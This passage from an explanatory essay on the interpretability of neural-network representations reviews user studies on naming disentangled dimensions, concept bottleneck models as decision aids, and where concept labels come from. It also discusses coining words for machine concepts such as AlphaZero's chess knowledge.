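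The definition of alignment can miss this even when we apply it to the viewer's own concepts. The map from those concepts to the dimension averages over everything the viewer can't see, so the difference between red and green becomes noise. If red and green are equally common, the one colour the viewer sees for both has an average reading of 0.17, while blue has an average of 0.67. The dimension can therefore count as aligned even though individual readings will puzzle the viewer.

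An apple looks ripe because of biological processes that most people have no concepts for and couldn't describe. They recognise "redness", which describes the result of those processes. A network that recovered every biological cause would match the generative factors perfectly, but most people couldn't understand its representation.

Retraining the network wouldn't help a patient who doesn't know the word "intraepithelial", which means inside the layer of cells that lines a body surface. Someone has to teach the patient the word or write the explanation in other terms, so calling a dimension interpretable makes little sense without saying who will read it.

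### Asking people to predict

The most direct check is to ask people to predict the model's output. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), Hase and Bansal distinguished two versions of this test in 2020. In *forward simulation*, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person also sees the output for that input, and predicts what the model will do when the input changes.

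Both versions can test a name. We could show people a sprite and ask them to predict its reading on "size", or show them a sprite with its reading, make the sprite bluer, and ask them to predict the new reading. The second, counterfactual version is closer to the name transfer game because it tests what should stay the same as well as what should change. If people predict that the "size" reading will stay the same when the sprite gets bluer, but it changes, the name misled them.

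The test can also run in the other direction, with people controlling the dimensions. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, showed people two pictures that a network had generated from different lists of numbers. Each person used sliders, one for each dimension, to make the first picture match the second. On dSprites the pictures had to agree by 90 per cent, and people could skip a task after 30 seconds of trying. Someone who knows that a slider controls size can set it in one movement instead of experimenting.

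### Did disentangled models do better with people?

Ross and colleagues compared an ordinary autoencoder, a VAE and a "ground-truth" model whose five dimensions were the true factors. They used dSprites and *Sinelines*, a set of curves that each combine a straight line with a wave. For each dataset, 15 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, tried all three models and rated their difficulty from 1 to 7:

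| Model | dSprites: DCI | Solved | Difficulty | Sinelines: DCI | Solved | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.14 | 15% | 6.9 | 0.21 | 34% | 5.9 |
| VAE | 0.40 | 51% | 6.2 | 0.40 | 63% | 4.1 |
| Ground truth | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |

On both datasets, people solved far more tasks with the disentangled ground-truth model than with the autoencoder. The VAE came in between.

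The two VAEs have the same DCI score, but people rated the one for sprites almost as difficult as the autoencoder and the one for curves about as easy as the ground truth. A smaller study, in which participants described their thinking aloud, suggests why. On the curves, one slider controlled the slope and another the height. On the sprites, two sliders moved the object diagonally, which confused one participant even after they worked out that both controlled position. "Position" is a correct name for that pair, as with a block of dimensions, but the participant couldn't tell from it which slider to move. Because the movement was also nonlinear and this is one person's experience, it is only weak evidence that blocks are harder to use than separate dimensions.

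Ross and colleagues also tried a more familiar test, in which people saw a picture and used example pictures to decide whether one hidden dimension was low, medium or high. This test didn't clearly separate the models. On Sinelines, when people saw examples at each level, they were right 81 per cent of the time with the autoencoder and only 65 per cent with the ground truth. Participants in the smaller study said they had looked for similar pictures without working out what the dimension meant. The ground-truth model was also at a disadvantage because two of its factors across the datasets, rotation and phase, are angles. Values near zero and near a full turn look almost the same, so people couldn't tell "low" from "high".

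For handwritten digits, nobody has a list of true factors. Ross and colleagues gave each model to a separate group of 15 workers, with a looser match of 75 per cent:

| Model, with five dimensions | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 38% |
| VAE | 40% |
| InfoGAN | 51% |
| β-TCVAE | 62% |
| β-TCVAE with digit labels | 73% |

The last model had a control for choosing the digit, learned from labels, so its lead comes partly from supervision. Comparing the β-TCVAE with the autoencoder is a fairer test of disentanglement alone. These groups are small, and even the gap between the autoencoder and the labelled model narrowly missed the study's very strict significance threshold on this measure, though it passed on another.

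The true gaps are probably wider than reported, because the researchers excluded anyone who solved none of the seven tasks. In versions with ten dimensions, the remaining participants solved 35 per cent of tasks with the autoencoder and 71 per cent with the labelled model. But the exclusion left only 42 per cent of participants for the autoencoder, compared with 88 per cent for the labelled model. If we count everyone excluded as scoring zero, the averages fall to about 15 and 62 per cent.

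The names people chose are even more relevant to name transfer. Ten students labelled the sliders as they worked, five of them with the five-dimensional models. For the control that set the digit, the students independently wrote "number", "Digit", "Class" and "digit". They also largely agreed on which slider rotated it. On average, only a fifth of the students could name any of the autoencoder's dimensions.

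People did better with disentangled models, at least on sprites, curves and digits. But the study tests the mapping from dimensions to pictures. It doesn't show that the network would detect the same properties in a new photograph, or that a classifier would use them as people expect.

### Named concepts as a decision aid

More recent studies mostly ask whether named concepts help people do a job. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two studies with 705 participants in total. One group classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure" and "operational tone". The other told apart two species of sparrow, using concepts such as "striped chest" and "white throat". Each person classified ten items, and the model was right about eight of them. Participants received one of four levels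 of support:

| Support | Correct on emails | Correct on birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| The answer and its concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The same, with concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

Showing the concepts produced no significant overall gain over showing the model's answer alone in either study. But on emails that the model got wrong, people who saw the concepts were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for those who saw only the answer, though this difference was barely significant.

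Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts help most when the task is difficult, the concepts are easy to identify and people interact with them. The evidence that interaction matters comes from the bird task. About a third of the people who could change the concepts never did. Excluding them raises the group's accuracy to 86 per cent, just significantly better than with the answer alone. But the people who remain may have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion made no difference in the email task. This only partly answers the objection, because extra effort may help more with unfamiliar birds. The two tasks also differ in familiarity and in the clarity of their concepts, so the studies can't establish which of these mattered.

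The changes people made give a rough indication of whether they understood the concepts as the annotators did:

| | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a reading that contradicted the annotation | 22% | 33% |
| Changed a reading that matched the annotation | 9% | 5% |

People were better at telling right readings from wrong ones for bird concepts such as "striped chest" than for the vaguer email concepts. They probably changed some readings to see how that would affect the answer. Even so, they left at least two thirds of the wrong readings unchanged.

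Correcting a concept also doesn't guarantee a better answer. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) studied 12 people trained in dermatology and 104 others who played blackjack. Among the blackjack players, seeing the model's concepts improved accuracy compared with seeing no explanation, but those who changed the concepts did not do significantly better than those who didn't. The dermatologists' changes often brought the concepts closer to the annotations without making the model's diagnoses more accurate. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model weighted the concepts differently from the people using it. The concepts may therefore have been named correctly even though people misjudged how they affected the model's answers.

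The same study shows why asking people whether they understand is a poor substitute for testing them. Card players who saw the more accurate model's output without an explanation rated it 0.74 on average on a scale of explanation quality, as high as the ratings from some groups that had concepts and could change them.

Text explanations have produced better results on forward simulation. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) introduced the ECO-Concept method and tested whether people could infer a model's outputs from its explanations. They were right for 98 per cent of beer reviews and 87 per cent of news articles, compared with 83 and 78 per cent for another concept-based method. These results are useful evidence about whole explanations but weaker evidence about individual names. If an explanation lists "goal" and "referee", readers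 can guess that the model's answer was "sport" even if the "referee" dimension also responds to the weather.

*InfoDisent* (2024) tested explanations that separate the information in an image classifier in two studies, each with 60 participants per dataset. Participants did better than random guessing, but testing whether the separation helped would require a comparison with people who saw explanations from a more entangled model. None of these later studies makes that comparison, so Ross and colleagues' results remain the most direct evidence among the studies discussed here.

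Some researchers replace the participants with language models to save money. *ConSim* (2025) does this to run far more experiments than would be possible with people. It presents the results as an approximation that can motivate human studies, and cites evidence that simulated and human results tend to agree. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns in its full title that these simulators can bypass the explanations. For example, a capable model could solve the task itself and guess that the other model did too. A simulator's success also wouldn't show that a particular patient understands "intraepithelial", because the simulator may know words that the patient doesn't.

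### Whose meaning do the labels capture?

The studies above took most of their concepts from existing labels. Somebody has to supply those labels, and the choice affects both the cost and the meaning that the network learns:

| Source | Cost | Whose meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The person who will read the explanation | High, because each new reader has to label examples | That reader's |
| Crowd workers | Low for everyday concepts, but they lack specialist knowledge | Usually the majority's |
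| An existing dataset | Very low once the dataset exists | The original annotators' |
| A foundation model | Low for each label | A mixture of the meanings in its training data |

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), 432 online participants judged whether each dimension extracted from vision models reflected an object's meaning, its visual properties, both or neither. On average, they agreed with the majority on 65 per cent of trials. When the researchers split the participants into two halves, the majorities matched only 57 per cent of the time. The paper calls the majority labels stable, which seems to overstate the agreement. Participants didn't have to name the dimensions, but people who can't agree on what kind of property a dimension represents are unlikely to agree on its name.

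Participants can also write their own labels. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024), 12 people each suggested up to five labels for every dimension of a network after viewing images from progressively lower levels of that dimension. Seeing several levels helps because a name should fit both low and high readings. Asking for several labels also preserves disagreements that a majority vote would remove.

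CUB, the collection of bird photographs that Bogani and colleagues used, assigns concepts to whole species, so a bird photographed from behind can be labelled "striped breast" even though its breast isn't visible. A network trained on these labels might learn that "striped breast" means "belongs to a species with a striped breast". The researchers had to choose images in which every concept was visible and check the labels by hand.

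Foundation models remove most of the labour, but their accuracy varies widely. Debole and colleagues compared labels from several vision-language models with expert annotations in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*. They measured *precision*, the share of concepts marked as present that really were, and *recall*, the share of present concepts that the model found:

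| Images | Best labelling model | Precision and recall |
|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | G-DINO | Both above 90% |
| CelebA (faces) | LLaVa | Both above 67% |
| Shapes3D (simple rendered scenes) | CLIP | Both barely above 30% |

The simplest pictures produced the worst labels. Debole and colleagues suspect that accuracy depends partly on whether the labelling model's training data included similar descriptions, and descriptions of birds are much more common than descriptions of plain shapes in coloured rooms. They also think larger models might do better, and the models they tested are old by the standards of 2026. The 90 per cent for CUB also needs some caution, because the species-level annotation counts a labelling model as wrong when it correctly labels a bird's breast as not visible.

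Errors in the labels affect what a network learns. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026), also by Debole and colleagues, reports that bottleneck models trained on labels from vision-language models can learn substantially worse concepts than models trained in the ordinary way. It proposes refining them with a minimal number of annotations.

Even accurate labels may not capture what the reader means by a name. *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* warns that labels from online sources or language models may omit a concept the reader needs or combine several meanings under one name. It suggests training the network on general labels first, then adjusting it with a few labels from the reader.

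How well this works depends on how the reader's concept differs from the network's. Suppose the network has an accurate size dimension, and we only need to find where a particular reader draws the line between "small" and "large". If we show a sprite in the middle of the remaining range each time, every consistent answer halves that range, so seven answers locate the line to within 1 per cent of the original range. But if "large" also depends on shape for this reader, they will have to label many more sprites. If it depends on something the network doesn't represent, adjusting the last step won't help.

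The article also suggests asking the reader about only the least aligned concepts. This would save effort, but it requires first estimating which concepts those are without a full set of labels, a problem the article does not solve.

### Is alignment enough, and is it required?

According to the article, even perfect alignment doesn't ensure understanding, because a person may be inattentive, confused or overloaded, or the explanation may be badly presented. The user studies provide some evidence for each of these problems.

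Inattention is common even among paid participants. Bogani and colleagues excluded 209 of the 551 people in their bird study for failing attention checks or repeatedly leaving the browser tab. They also limited each model to six concepts because earlier work suggested that people find long lists impractical. In Ross and colleagues' interviews about digits, people rated their understanding of the labelled model's dimensions at 3.6 out of 5 when there were five continuous dimensions or controls in total, and at 2.4 when there were ten. Overload could plausibly explain the drop, but the extra dimensions may also have been harder to name.

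The best evidence that presentation affects people's judgments comes from the ground-truth model for sprites. In one version of the test with a single hidden dimension, pictures ran from left to right as the dimension increased. People almost always judged vertical position correctly but struggled with horizontal position, apparently because the sprite moved in the same direction as the row of pictures. Both dimensions were perfectly disentangled, so the layout seems to explain the difference.

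These are all failures of communication, and a better interface might fix them. The blackjack and dermatology results point to another problem missing from the article's list. A reader can understand every name and still not know how the model combines the concepts. Alignment covers only the names, and the reader also needs to follow the explanation's reasoning.

The email study modestly supports the article's other claim, that alignment doesn't have to be perfect. Concepts such as "time pressure" have no sharp boundaries, but seeing them seemed to help people resist the model's mistakes.

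The article's comparison with ordinary conversation is a bit too optimistic. When two people mean different things by "urgent", one of them can notice a strange answer and ask. Someone reading a list of concept values can't check the meaning this way unless they can change the input or the concepts and see what happens. Small differences in meaning also matter most near a boundary. If a model's and a doctor's thresholds for a "large" tumour differ by a millimetre, their labels will match for most patients but differ for exactly those whose treatment might depend on the label.

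Aligning only the values in use is reasonable as long as the use stays the same. If the model that sorts apples has to handle a new variety that is yellow when ripe, its explanations will rely on a value that nobody has checked. A team that accepts partial alignment should therefore record which values it tested.

### Concepts without a word

One student in the digit study felt they could understand what some sliders did but had no agreed word for it. All the methods so far start from names people already have, so they would leave such dimensions unnamed.

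In chess, people have learned concepts from a machine. AlphaZero learned to play at a superhuman level without training on human games. For *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), researchers searched its internal representation for concepts without a list of names. They kept a concept only if they could teach it to another AI agent, which showed it was informative, and a comparison of AlphaZero's games with human games suggested it was new.

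Four of the world's top grandmasters then studied chess positions that served as prototypes of the concepts. All four did better afterwards than in a baseline test. The researchers left the machine's representation unchanged and tried to extend the players' concepts. The result suggests that this may be possible without first finding a word for each concept, but four players are very few, and they were unusually well prepared to learn from chess positions. The researchers also note that one plan may contain several concepts, so a player who finds the right moves may not have learned the intended one.

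*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) proposes inventing words for such concepts. A new word would let people refer to a machine concept briefly and combine it with words they already know. The paper distinguishes reference from understanding, since people can use a word for something they don't yet grasp. It argues that a successful new word should name something just beyond what people understand now, at a useful level of abstraction.

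We could call the earlier blend of size and hue, 0.6s + 0.4h, "glim". People might learn from examples that a large red sprite and a small blue one can have the same glim. Someone who understood the word could rank new sprites by glim and predict how much a sprite's glim would rise if it turned bluer.

Without such a test, naming would be too easy, because researchers can invent a word for any dimension, however tangled, just as they can merge blocks until every representation passes. To test "glim" fairly, researchers would teach it to several people separately, using the same set of sprites, and then ask them to predict the readings for sprites that none of them had seen.
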